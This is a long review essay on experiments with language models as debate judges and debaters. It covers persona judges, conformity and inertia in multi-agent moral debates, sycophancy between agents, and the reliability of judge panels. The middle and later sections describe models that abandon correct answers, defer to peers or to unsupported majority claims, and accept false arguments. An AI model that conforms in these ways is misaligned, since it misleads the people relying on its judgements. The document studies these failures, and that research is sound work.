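People with a false belief corrected 36% of their wrong answers, more than any model did, but that is only 13 people out of 36, and the gap between them and GPT-4o could be due to chance. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too sweeping for these results. With the two belief groups combined, GPT-4o improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, and both gains were statistically significant.

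Models and people differed more when the judge held a false general belief but had still answered the specific question correctly. The debate led the five models to abandon the correct answer in 91 of 113 such cases, but only two of nine people did so.

The design of the debates may explain this. Each debater had to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so the transcript made it obvious which answer went with which belief. A model told to believe that supersonic aircraft don't exist could pick the debater who agreed. The debate would then have shown the model which answer fit its assigned belief without persuading it. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

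The paper acknowledges a related problem. Its system prompt told judges to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when its assigned belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when it was true. A single adviser could pull it away from its assigned belief, while two opposed debaters left it closer to that belief than before. People became more accurate after debate but not after consultancy, where their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their confidence rose after the debates, from 58 to 68 on a scale of 100, while the average confidence of all five models in the table fell.

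### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

In the COVID-19 study, a persona raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 69.8% to between 77% and 79%. In the 2026 experiment, its accuracy after debate was 60.9% with an assigned belief, compared with 84.8% without one. GPT-4o was the judge in both studies, so differences between models can't explain the opposite results.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the effect of a persona depends on how strongly the assigned beliefs override what a model already knows, and the designs of the two experiments support this. In the 2026 experiment, half of the judges received a belief that pointed to the wrong answer on every question about its subject. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy of about 51% after the debates therefore mostly reflects the researchers' decision to assign true and false beliefs equally often.

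The COVID-19 profiles didn't settle the claims in this way. Before the debates, the sceptics were right almost as often as the mainstream judges. On most claims, a model playing a sceptic could therefore stay in character and still use what it knew about the research. This explains why the profiles did less damage, but not why they improved accuracy. The improvement may have come from the beliefs, the demographics or some other difference between the prompts, which the study didn't vary separately.

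The studies also measured different outcomes. Rahman and colleagues compared the final accuracy of each type of judge, so a persona judge that knew the answer from the start would count as a success. Carro and colleagues measured how far the debate moved each judge. A persona judge can be right more often than people and still be harder to correct when its persona is wrong. It may also matter that judges in Rahman and colleagues' study could ask questions and that its debaters had sources to cite.

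### Personas on questions with no answer key

The claim that persona judges outperform people doesn't apply to questions of value. If a persona judge imitates a plumber and disagrees with him about a car ban, the judge has only failed to predict his view, and nobody can say it has corrected him.

Researchers can measure a model's agreement with a particular person without knowing the correct answer, so they could measure it on the car ban just as they did on COVID-19. The level of agreement might be quite different, though. It could be lower because people and models can agree about masks when the evidence leads both to the right answer, which can't happen in a dispute about values. But it could also be higher, because a person's verdict on the car ban might depend more on her values than her verdict on a claim about droplets depended on her general beliefs about COVID-19.

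The 2026 results suggest another problem with detailed profiles. If the plumber's profile says that he opposes restrictions on cars, the judge may pick the debater who opposes the ban, regardless of what either debater says. The city could have learned the same thing by reading the profile. If the profile left out his opinion of the ban, the judge's verdict would be a real prediction.

Neither study tested personas with moral or political views on subjective or value-laden questions. Carro and colleagues write that existing debate experiments rely mainly on questions with known answers, and they name their own 2025 experiment as the exception. In that experiment, however, they described a persona only to the debaters, so the results don't show how judges given a persona decide.

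The 2026 experiment excluded questions of value because a change of opinion on such a question would not show better judgement. There are plans to study these questions separately, using measures such as bias and fairness.

A useful control would be to swap the profiles. Suppose a judge given a plumber's profile agrees with the plumber's verdicts in 65% of debates. If it agrees with him just as often when given a schoolteacher's profile, its agreement doesn't depend on information specific to the plumber.

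### Stereotypes

A persona can replace a person's opinions with a stereotype of people like her. The 2026 experiment shows how easily this can happen. Carro and colleagues created the characters for persona capping based on who they expected to hold which beliefs. The ten characters meant to hold true beliefs included a physicist, an astronomer and an atheist biologist. Of the ten meant to hold false beliefs, six were religious, and the others included artists and a peace activist. The researchers wanted judges with false beliefs and weren't trying to represent religious people accurately, but a model told only to play a religious person might give that character false beliefs too.

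The models didn't simply follow these stereotypes. With capping alone, Llama and Qwen chose the false answer only 34% and 37% of the time when playing characters meant to hold false beliefs. Gemma did so 77% of the time but also became less accurate when playing scientists and other well-informed characters, so capping may have disrupted its knowledge in general.

Using real people's stated beliefs, as in the COVID-19 study, reduces the need for stereotypes but doesn't remove it, because a profile can't cover everything. For example, a profile might include a plumber's views on masks and vaccines but not on clean air, which the model would then have to infer.

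### Too little variety within a group

People with the same general belief often disagree about particular questions. In the 2026 experiment, people's specific answers were consistent with their general beliefs 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the models that were assigned beliefs to stand in for them.

This also made the two camps look further apart. Before the debate, people with true beliefs were right 42 points more often than people with false ones, and the debate narrowed the gap to 26 points. Among the five larger models, the gap after the debate ranged from 68 to 94 points. A city that used such judges to represent the two sides of the car ban might conclude that its residents were much more divided and less open to argument than they are.

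The problem arises partly because the prompts assigned beliefs without the doubts people have about them. The yes-or-no answers in the COVID-19 profiles have the same weakness, since they describe a hesitant sceptic and a committed one in the same words. Profiles could state how strongly a person holds each belief. Using many profiles from a representative sample would also add variety that repeated runs of one profile can't. Researchers would still have to compare the results with people's judgments, because different profiles could produce very similar judges.

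### Drift from the assigned view

A judge can also lose its persona as it reads. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a persona with false beliefs, went from 3.5% to 20.2% correct. The arguments may have persuaded it, or it may have reverted to what it learned in training. Either would raise its accuracy, because what it learned agrees with the facts in this case.

Some of the movement in judges' answers comes from the order of the arguments. When the prompt gave the small open models a true belief, their accuracy after the debate depended heavily on which side came first. Gemma was right 94.8% of the time when the correct argument came first and 29.3% when it came second. Averaging over both orders could make this look like a gradual loss of the persona, although the model was mostly choosing whichever side came first.

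To separate drift from persuasion, researchers could give some judges an unrelated text of the same length as the debate and then ask for their answers again. If a judge playing an opponent of the car ban shifts towards supporting it after reading about medieval pottery, the shift can't be the result of arguments about cars.

Reminding the judge of its persona just before the verdict might reduce drift, but it could also stop the judge from responding to the debate. How much it should respond depends on its purpose. A judge meant to predict a particular plumber's verdict should change its position when he would, and one meant to represent plumbers in general should change its position as often as they do. If the city only wants to hear the case from a plumber's point of view, it has less reason to let the judge abandon that view.

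## Conformity when models debate moral dilemmas with each other

Models can also settle a moral dilemma among themselves, without a separate judge. Each model gives a verdict, explains it, reads what the others wrote and may then change its verdict. Whether it does depends partly on inertia, its tendency to keep its verdict from the previous round, and conformity, its tendency to adopt a verdict because other models in the debate have given it.

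Suppose a woman reports her neighbour for parking his van across her drive, and she asks whether she was wrong. One model blames her and another blames the neighbour. If the first model then adopts the second's view, it may have learned something from the second's explanation, or it may simply have conformed.

### A thousand disputes from Reddit

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025, revised 2026), Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate dilemmas from the same Reddit forum they had used in their earlier tests of altered posts. They started with 3,272 posts from early 2025 and kept the 1,000 on which human commenters disagreed most. The models chose from the same five verdicts as in the earlier tests, which included blaming everyone or no one.

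In the simultaneous protocol, two models answer without seeing each other's response. If they agree, the debate ends. Otherwise, each reads the other's verdict and explanation and answers again, for up to four rounds. In the turn-by-turn protocol, the second model reads the first model's answer before giving its own, even in the first round. The prompts for both protocols prioritize finding the correct verdict over reaching consensus and instruct the models not to switch to an incorrect verdict just to agree.

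The simultaneous debates had these results:

| Pair | Agree in first round | Agree later | Never agree | Share of dilemmas on which each model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

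GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, so its debates usually ended with its initial verdict, which was usually lenient toward the person who wrote the post. In the first round, it blamed only the other party on 79% to 85% of dilemmas, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Gemini blamed the writer on about a third of dilemmas.

Some of the published figures can't be exact. The percentages for debates between Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, and Gemini's 41% revision rate against GPT-4.1 looks too high. Gemini and GPT-4.1 moved from disagreement to agreement in 290 debates. The paper seems to report that models changed their verdicts in only 5% to 8% of the debates that never reached agreement, which would add at most 14 changes. Gemini's rate should therefore be closer to 30%, which would still be far above GPT-4.1's.

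The debate prompt affected verdicts before any model had read another's argument. When Gemini judged the posts alone, it cleared the writer and blamed the other party in about 27% of them. In the first round of a simultaneous debate, it did so in about 51%, and its verdicts matched those it gave alone on only 54% of dilemmas. Claude's first-round verdicts matched those it gave alone on 71% to 78% of dilemmas, and GPT-4.1's matched on 85% to 87%. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the expectation of a debate may not be the only cause.

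### GPT-4.1 when models speak in turn

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently in the turn-by-turn protocol. It and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 answered first. Gemini also tended to follow the model before it, and roughly 90% of its debates ended in one round when it spoke second.

In simultaneous debate, GPT-4.1 initially disagreed with Claude on 339 dilemmas and changed its verdict on about 31 of them, or 9%. When GPT-4.1 spoke second, its first verdicts agreed with Claude's on 90% of dilemmas, up from 66% in simultaneous debate. If it would otherwise have disagreed on the same third of dilemmas, reading Claude's answer first changed roughly 70% of those verdicts.

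The strength of Claude's arguments can't explain that gap by itself, because GPT-4.1 read Claude's first-round explanations in both protocols. The main difference between the protocols was whether GPT-4.1 had already committed to a verdict.

### An equation for inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted an equation to the debates to separate these influences. In each round, every possible verdict v gets a score:

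score(v) = θ_mv + φ_dv + α_m · same(v) + γ_prev,m · n_prev(v) + γ_within,m · n_within(v)

The subscript m stands for the model and d for the dilemma. The terms are:

- θ_mv, the model's baseline preference for the verdict, which for GPT-4.1 would be high for clearing the writer.
- φ_dv, the dilemma effect, meaning how strongly this particular dispute pulls every model towards the verdict.
- α_m, the model's inertia. The factor same(v) is 1 if the model gave this verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise.
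- γ_prev,m, the model's conformity to earlier rounds. It counts once for each time another agent gave this verdict in those rounds, a number written n_prev(v).
- γ_within,m, its conformity within the current round. It counts once for each agent that has already given this verdict in the round, so it plays no part in simultaneous debate.

The probability of a verdict is e^score(v) divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the verdicts. Suppose there are only two verdicts on the woman who reported the van, and the baseline and dilemma terms are equal for both. A model with an inertia of 2 blamed her in the last round, and one opponent has since exerted a conformity of 1 towards blaming the neighbour. The model will keep its verdict with probability

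e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

If the opponent exerts a conformity of 3, the probability falls to e² / (e² + e³), or about 0.27. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so doubling the model's inertia would not change it if the pressure on the model grew by the same amount.

The table gives the estimates, including those for DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested later. The last two columns apply them to the same simplified case of two verdicts with equal baselines.

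| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within a round | Keeps its verdict after one opposing answer (simultaneous) | Follows the first speaker in round one (in turn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 2.22 | 87% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.48 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 75% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.65 | 74% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.29 | −0.13 | −0.70 | 92% | 33% |

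These estimates help explain GPT-4.1's reversal. In the first round of a turn-by-turn debate, it has no previous verdict to keep, so inertia does not offset its strong conformity. In simultaneous debate, it gives a verdict before it sees any other model's answer, and inertia then works against changing it. DeepSeek-V3.2 has equally high inertia, but its conformity is negative, so it follows the first speaker less often than chance.

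The equation probably overstates inertia. It has a term for each model's average preferences and one for each dilemma's effect on all the models, but none for how a particular model tends to judge a particular dilemma. If GPT-4.1 blames the neighbour twice because it would give that verdict whenever asked, the equation counts the second verdict partly as inertia. GPT-4.1's solo verdicts matched its first-round verdicts about 86% of the time, so this could explain much of its apparent inertia.

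Claude's near-zero conformity within a round is an average over several partners, so opposite effects may have cancelled out. Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 about 40% of the time after reading GPT-4.1's answer and 66% of the time when neither model could see the other's answer. Claude may therefore have moved away from GPT-4.1's view, although the two protocols also used different prompts, which could have contributed to the gap.

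### Shared values and changed prompts

The researchers also tested whether models that agree on a verdict give similar reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The similarity of two explanations is the number of values they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two explanations that each cite five values and share three have a similarity of 3/7, or 0.43. A human annotator's labels averaged a similarity of 0.53 with Gemini's, so individual labels are quite uncertain.

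GPT-4.1 cited personal autonomy, boundaries and honest communication more often than its opponents, while Claude and Gemini favoured constructive and empathetic dialogue. The average similarity between two models was 0.42 to 0.48 in rounds where they agreed on the verdict and 0.27 to 0.32 where they disagreed. Similarity rose by 30% to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, and by much less in debates that never reached consensus.

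Agreement on the verdict seems enough to explain the strong link that Sachdeva and van Nuenen see between sharing values and reaching consensus, whatever caused the agreement. A model that has just switched to blaming the neighbour has to justify its new verdict, and it will probably cite the values that anyone would cite for it. After a debate reached consensus, the similarity between the models' values was 0.42 to 0.45, no higher than the average for all rounds in which the models agreed. Most of those were first rounds, in which neither model had read the other's explanation.

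An experiment with the prompt also suggests that the values a model cites don't determine its verdicts. Telling the models to emphasise empathy raised the share of messages citing it from about 25% to nearly 50% for GPT-4.1 and from about 30% to 40% for Claude, but the rates of consensus and changed verdicts stayed much the same.

Other changes to the prompt did affect those rates. When it gave consensus the same importance as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often, although GPT-4.1 still did so much less than the others. According to the paper's text, consensus did not become more common, but its own table contradicts this for two of the three pairs:

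| Pair | Never agree: original prompt | Never agree: consensus matters equally | Never agree: convince your opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

Smaller models may be less able to use a debate. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict on about 45% of dilemmas, more than any other model, yet it failed to reach consensus in 28% to 31% of its debates. The 70B version failed in 8% to 15%. Two models can change their verdicts often and still disagree if each switches to the verdict the other is abandoning.

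These results come from a single run of each debate, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The averages over 1,000 dilemmas are probably stable, but another run could change the outcome for any one dispute.

### Separating conformity from persuasion

The Reddit data don't establish that γ measures conformity, because the models always saw a verdict and an explanation together. If Claude points out that the van blocked the woman's only way out and GPT-4.1 then blames the neighbour, Claude may have persuaded it. The equation would give the same result if GPT-4.1 had copied the verdict without considering the explanation. GPT-4.1 might also have changed its verdict if someone had just asked it to think again.

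Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these causes on questions with an answer key. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions independently. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy then answered again under three conditions, always starting from its original answer. In one it only reconsidered, in another it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases:

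| Pattern of answers | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes on reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Doesn't change on reconsidering alone, but adopts another copy's answer after seeing answers only | 960 | 18.5% |
| Changes in neither of those conditions, but adopts another copy's answer after seeing reasoning too | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changes | 1,687 | 32.4% |

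The researchers call the second pattern "strict conformity", and the third is the closest to persuasion. By this count, conformity was about twice as common as persuasion by reasoning, and simple instability was more common than both together. Copies that had also changed their answers when reconsidering alone made 55% of the changes that followed seeing other copies' answers.

These shares depend on the method. Each copy reconsidered alone only once, so some unstable copies may have kept their answer by chance, and their later changes would count as conformity if they happened to match another copy's answer. Conversely, a copy that changed its answer alone counts as unstable even if it would have followed the others anyway. Instability also varies by model. When reconsidering the same set of questions alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

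Conformity sometimes helped. Of the 960 cases, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Persuasion by reasoning did no better, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors. After the debate, the majority vote was right on 77.35% of questions, the same as when each copy reconsidered alone.

Even an empty explanation can make a model more likely to accept another agent's answer. In a separate test, another agent gave GPT-4o one wrong answer on cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to conform. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.8% of the time when the agent only asserted that it was correct, 78.2% when the agent added general remarks that didn't address the problem, and 87.0% when it gave a plausible but false argument. The general remarks made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the answer, but the false argument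 was the most effective for all three models tested.

### When a model decides to change

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) divided the causes differently. They published their 2,400 questions with the results in October 2026. Of these, 800 are about values, including 220 moral trade-offs with no answer key, such as whether a school should separate pupils by ability when this raises average results but widens the gap between groups. Three copies of one small open model answered the questions and then debated for three rounds. In a matched control, each copy reconsidered its answers alone for the same number of rounds.

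The researchers first asked when a model settles on its new answer. They stopped it after it had read the other copies' messages but before it had written any reasoning, and forced it to choose. The table covers only cases in which the model later changed its answer, and shows how often the forced choice already matched the new one.

| Model | After reading other copies | When reconsidering alone |
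|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

For Qwen, the figure after reading other copies was 75% to 78% on moral trade-offs and on questions from a dataset about ethical frameworks. So an explanation that seems to reason towards a new verdict often justifies one the model has already chosen. Debate transcripts are therefore poor evidence of why a model changed its verdict.

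A model may still have decided because of the arguments it read. To test this, Batra and colleagues gave it either only the other copies' final answers or their reasoning with the final-answer line removed. They measured how far each version moved the model towards the other answer. On values questions, reasoning accounted for 70.0% of the combined effect for Qwen, 68.4% for Gemma and 65.8% for Llama.

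This seems to contradict the finding by Hao and colleagues that bare answers caused more changes than reasoning did, because the two studies measure different things. Hao and colleagues counted only the extra changes that reasoning produced in models that had resisted the bare answers. In the test by Batra and colleagues, the reasoning usually still reveals the answer. For example, a paragraph about the harm of separating pupils leaves little doubt about its conclusion, even without the final line. The 66% to 70% therefore includes any conformity to an answer the model could infer, and the share due to persuasion may be much smaller.

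The models also favoured answers labelled as their own. The researchers swapped the labels on two responses, presenting another copy's response as the model's own previous opinion and the model's own response as the other copy's. This multiplied the odds that the model would choose the answer labelled as its own by about 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. Some of what looks like inertia may therefore be a preference for whatever the prompt presents as the model's earlier view.

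The pattern also appears in moral judgement. Wang and Koch (2026) report in *Beyond Sycophancy* that models are more influenced by views presented as their own earlier judgements, and are generally more receptive to positions close to their current one. Claude's changes in the Reddit debates often fit the second finding. It most often moved between blaming only the other party and blaming both parties, whereas Gemini often switched from blaming the writer to clearing the writer completely.

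No experiment here fully separates conformity from persuasion on moral dilemmas. Researchers could separate them by running the three conditions from *Not All Flips Are Conformity* on the Reddit posts, several times each. They could also attach Claude's explanation for blaming the neighbour to a verdict that blames the woman. A model that follows the reasons would blame the neighbour, while one that follows the verdict would blame the woman.

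### Sycophancy between agents on questions with answers

Researchers have also described models' deference to each other as sycophancy, by analogy with deference to users. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define it as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's task. They also measured a related failure they call disagreement collapse, in which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the group doesn't end up unanimously right.

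In debates between two copies of Llama 3.3 70B on common-sense questions, disagreement collapse happened in 86% of the cases where it could. With three copies, it happened in 49%. The measure includes debates that end in continued disagreement, so it overstates how often an agent gave in. An agent that keeps a wrong answer can cause disagreement collapse as easily as one that gives up a right answer.

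The same study instructed debaters to be agreeable to different degrees. Groups made up entirely of highly agreeable debaters did worst, and groups that mixed agreeable and independent debaters did best. Some willingness to give way is useful because an agent with a wrong answer has to change it before the group can agree on the right one.

Models may conform even when they see only a few other agents' answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model solve difficult mathematics and science problems. Agents adopted the most common answer among their peers in up to 85.5% of cases, and conformity was high even when each agent saw only two others. Debate was no more accurate than having agents correct their own answers alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

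These results help to explain how agreement can spread, but their error rates don't apply to moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses a dataset's labels as the standard for moral questions. It tested nine models with claims that experts or a majority favoured an answer, without any supporting evidence. The models went along with these claims whether or not the favoured answer matched the label.

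### What a consensus shows about a dilemma

A consensus among models is weak evidence that a dilemma has a clear answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts that had divided human commenters, yet when all three of their models debated in turn, they reached a consensus on almost every post. Because consensus was so common, it can't be used to tell the easier disputes from the harder ones. It also hides the split among people that a judge would have to reproduce under the spread standard.

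The verdict can also depend on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the models cleared the writer and blamed the other party in over 70% of the three-way debates. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. If the models would clear the woman in one order and blame her in another, she can't learn much from either consensus about whether she was at fault.

Discussion can shift a group's verdict away from its members' initial views. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it was to cause harm for a greater good, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that discussed each dilemma for six rounds. In dilemmas about directly harming someone, such as the footbridge dilemma, being in a group raised the odds of a more accepting rating by a factor of about 1.8. Ratings did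 not change significantly when the harm was indirect.

All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three. The models answering alone don't seem to have had six rounds to reconsider, as the groups did, so longer reflection may have caused part of the shift. Even so, a model that is reluctant to endorse direct harm when it answers alone may not be as reluctant in a group of its copies.

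Agreement after discussion also carries less weight than the number of agents suggests. Batra and colleagues estimated how many independent voters three debating copies were worth, using

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the copies in whether they answer correctly. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the group is worth three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and it is worth one. After 12 rounds on questions that had initially divided them, the debating copies were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters. Copies that had reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

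That calculation needs reference answers, but agreement also grew on questions without them. The share of moral trade-offs on which Qwen's copies became unanimous was 37 percentage points higher with debate than with reconsidering alone. On the questions with reference answers, when two of the three copies agreed at the start and the group became unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, so the third copy's agreement usually added no information beyond the first vote.

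The verdicts models give before reading each other's answers are more useful than their final consensus. If Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all blame the neighbour in the first round, conformity can't be the reason. If they disagree at first and then agree, researchers should report the initial split and the results for other speaking orders alongside the consensus. But models can also agree because they learned from similar text, so even a unanimous first round shows only that they share a view of the dispute.

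## Panels of model judges

A panel uses several model judges to assess other people's arguments, in the hope that its members will outvote any one judge's mistakes. *Language Model Council* (2024) was an early proposal for collective judging on highly subjective tasks, such as responding to conflicts between people. Panels can combine their members' judgements in four main ways:

- **Independent voting:** each judge names a winner without seeing the other verdicts, and the majority decides.
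- **Averaging:** each judge scores both sides, and the side with the higher average wins.
- **Discussion to consensus:** the judges read each other's scores and reasons, then revise their own over several rounds.
- **Review:** a chief judge reads the other judges' verdicts and either picks one or writes its own.

Voting and averaging can produce different winners. Suppose four of five judges score the car ban's opponent one point above the advocate, and the fifth scores the advocate five points above the opponent. The opponent wins the vote 4–1, but the advocate's average score is 0.2 points higher. Averaging reflects how strongly each judge favours a side, but it also lets one judge with extreme scores decide the debate.

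### What a majority vote removes

Suppose each of five judges has a 70% chance of naming the right winner, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With nine judges, the figure rises to 90%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the majority of a large enough panel is almost certain to be right if voters are independent and each is right more often than not.

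The arithmetic is the same when the 70% measures a leaning. Suppose both sides argue equally well in a long series of debates, but each of the five judges gives 70% of them to the side supporting the car ban. The majority will then give that side 84% of the debates. Voting removes much of the random variation in the judges' verdicts, so their shared preference has more influence on the result. Averaging has a similar effect. If each judge's margin follows a bell curve centred on an advantage for the ban just large enough to produce the 70%, the five judges' average margin will favour the ban in 88% of debates.

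Judges' opposite leanings can cancel out. If two judges side with the ban in 70% of debates, two in 30% and the fifth in 50%, the majority sides with it in 50%. A fair panel on the car ban therefore needs judges whose stances on cars differ, which may be hard to find if most models lean the same way. Assigning the judges opposing personas would add variety, but they might then decide based on their personas rather than the debate.

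### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges also helps less when they tend to be wrong about the same debates. Suppose the five judges, each right 70% of the time, all give the same verdict in 39% of debates and vote independently in the rest. The panel will be right 78% of the time instead of 84%.

The 39% is close to what Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula that Batra and colleagues used for three debating copies gives, for nine judges,

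9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single judge was right on 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best judge requires an answer key, and the car ban question has none, so the fairer comparison there is with a judge picked at random. The nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the panel did better than a random pick would on average.

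Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Using models from different developers helped little, and Claude and Gemini had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair.

Newer models seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models, each voting under two prompts, were equivalent to about 3.8.

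The three newer models were still a much better panel. Their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 60.3% for the majority of the ten votes from the small models (with ties counted as wrong). The effective number of votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how good the judges are. It also can't detect every shared leaning. The five judges in the car ban example are independent, so they count as five full votes, but their majority is more one-sided than any single judge.

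### A strict judge and a lenient judge

Discussion among judges might correct mistakes that voting leaves in place. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles, which people had scored from 1 to 5 on criteria such as organisation and coherence. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen3.5.

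In the main panel, one copy of a model had instructions to be strict and another had instructions to be lenient. Both scored the text, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four rounds. The panel's score was the average of their final scores. Song and colleagues compared this panel with a single judge and with three variations designed to find out what caused any difference:

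- The strict judge worked alone, which tests the role without the discussion.
- Two neutral judges held the discussion, which tests the discussion without the roles.
- The strict and lenient judges saw each other's reasons but not their scores, which tests whether the numbers themselves pull the judges together.

The table gives averages over the six models, with essays first and summaries second. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores, and the rank correlation measures how closely the judges' ranking of the texts matches the human ranking.

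| Judges | Error | Rank correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 3.49 / 4.29 |
| Single judge | 0.644 / 0.682 | 0.504 / 0.458 | 3.35 / 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 / 0.884 | 0.499 / 0.447 | 2.73 / 3.67 |
| Two neutral judges | 0.733 / 0.687 | 0.451 / 0.447 | 3.25 / 3.96 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 0.935 / 0.813 | 0.424 / 0.409 | 2.90 / 3.83 |
| Strict and lenient judges, scores hidden | 1.040 / 0.994 | 0.399 / 0.368 | 2.77 / 3.67 |

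The single judge matched people best on both measures and both tasks. When the panel's two members couldn't see each other's scores, the panel did worse and their scores were further apart, so seeing the scores seems to have helped them coordinate. Song and colleagues conclude that the strict role, not the discussion, caused most of the panel's poorer match with people.

That conclusion fits the results on errors better than the results on rankings. On the essays, the strict role alone barely changed the rank correlation. Discussion between two neutral judges accounted for about two thirds of the full panel's drop in rank correlation on the essays, but less than a quarter on the summaries. Rankings matter more than errors for naming the winner of a debate.

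The panel's scores were also lower than a compromise between the two judges would explain. On the essays, the strict judge alone scored 0.75 points below people and the lenient judge alone scored 0.09 above, so their midpoint was 0.33 below, but the panel scored 0.59 below. The prompts may have contributed. For essays, they required the lenient judge to lower any score it had given without evidence, but only allowed the strict judge to raise a score that was too harsh. For summaries, the instructions were more balanced, and the panel scored 0.12 points below the midpoint, compared with 0.26 for essays.

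A single judge did not always do better than a panel. Two neutral Qwen3.5-27B judges had smaller errors than one on both tasks, and a strict and lenient pair of Gemma 3 12B judges had smaller errors than a single judge on the summaries. A single lenient judge also had a smaller average error (0.498) than a single neutral judge (0.582), though it ranked the texts less well. People had scored these texts generously, so leniency alone could bring a judge's scores closer to theirs.

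### Panels that debate and panels that review

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether panels reduce known biases. The judges compared pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers then followed Ye and colleagues' CALM procedure, swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one, adding a statement that most people preferred one, or asking the judge to work through the task before assessing the answers.

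In the debating panel, a judge gave a verdict, and in each of three rounds a critic challenged it and the judge could revise it. In the reviewing panel, a chief judge read several models' verdicts and either selected one or wrote its own. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same after each change, averaged across GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 on the MT-Bench questions. Each model debated a copy of itself or reviewed verdicts from four models.

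| Format | Order swapped | One answer lengthened | Majority opinion added | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 80.9% | 72.7% | 75.9% | 84.6% |
| Debate with a critic | 69.7% | 65.3% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
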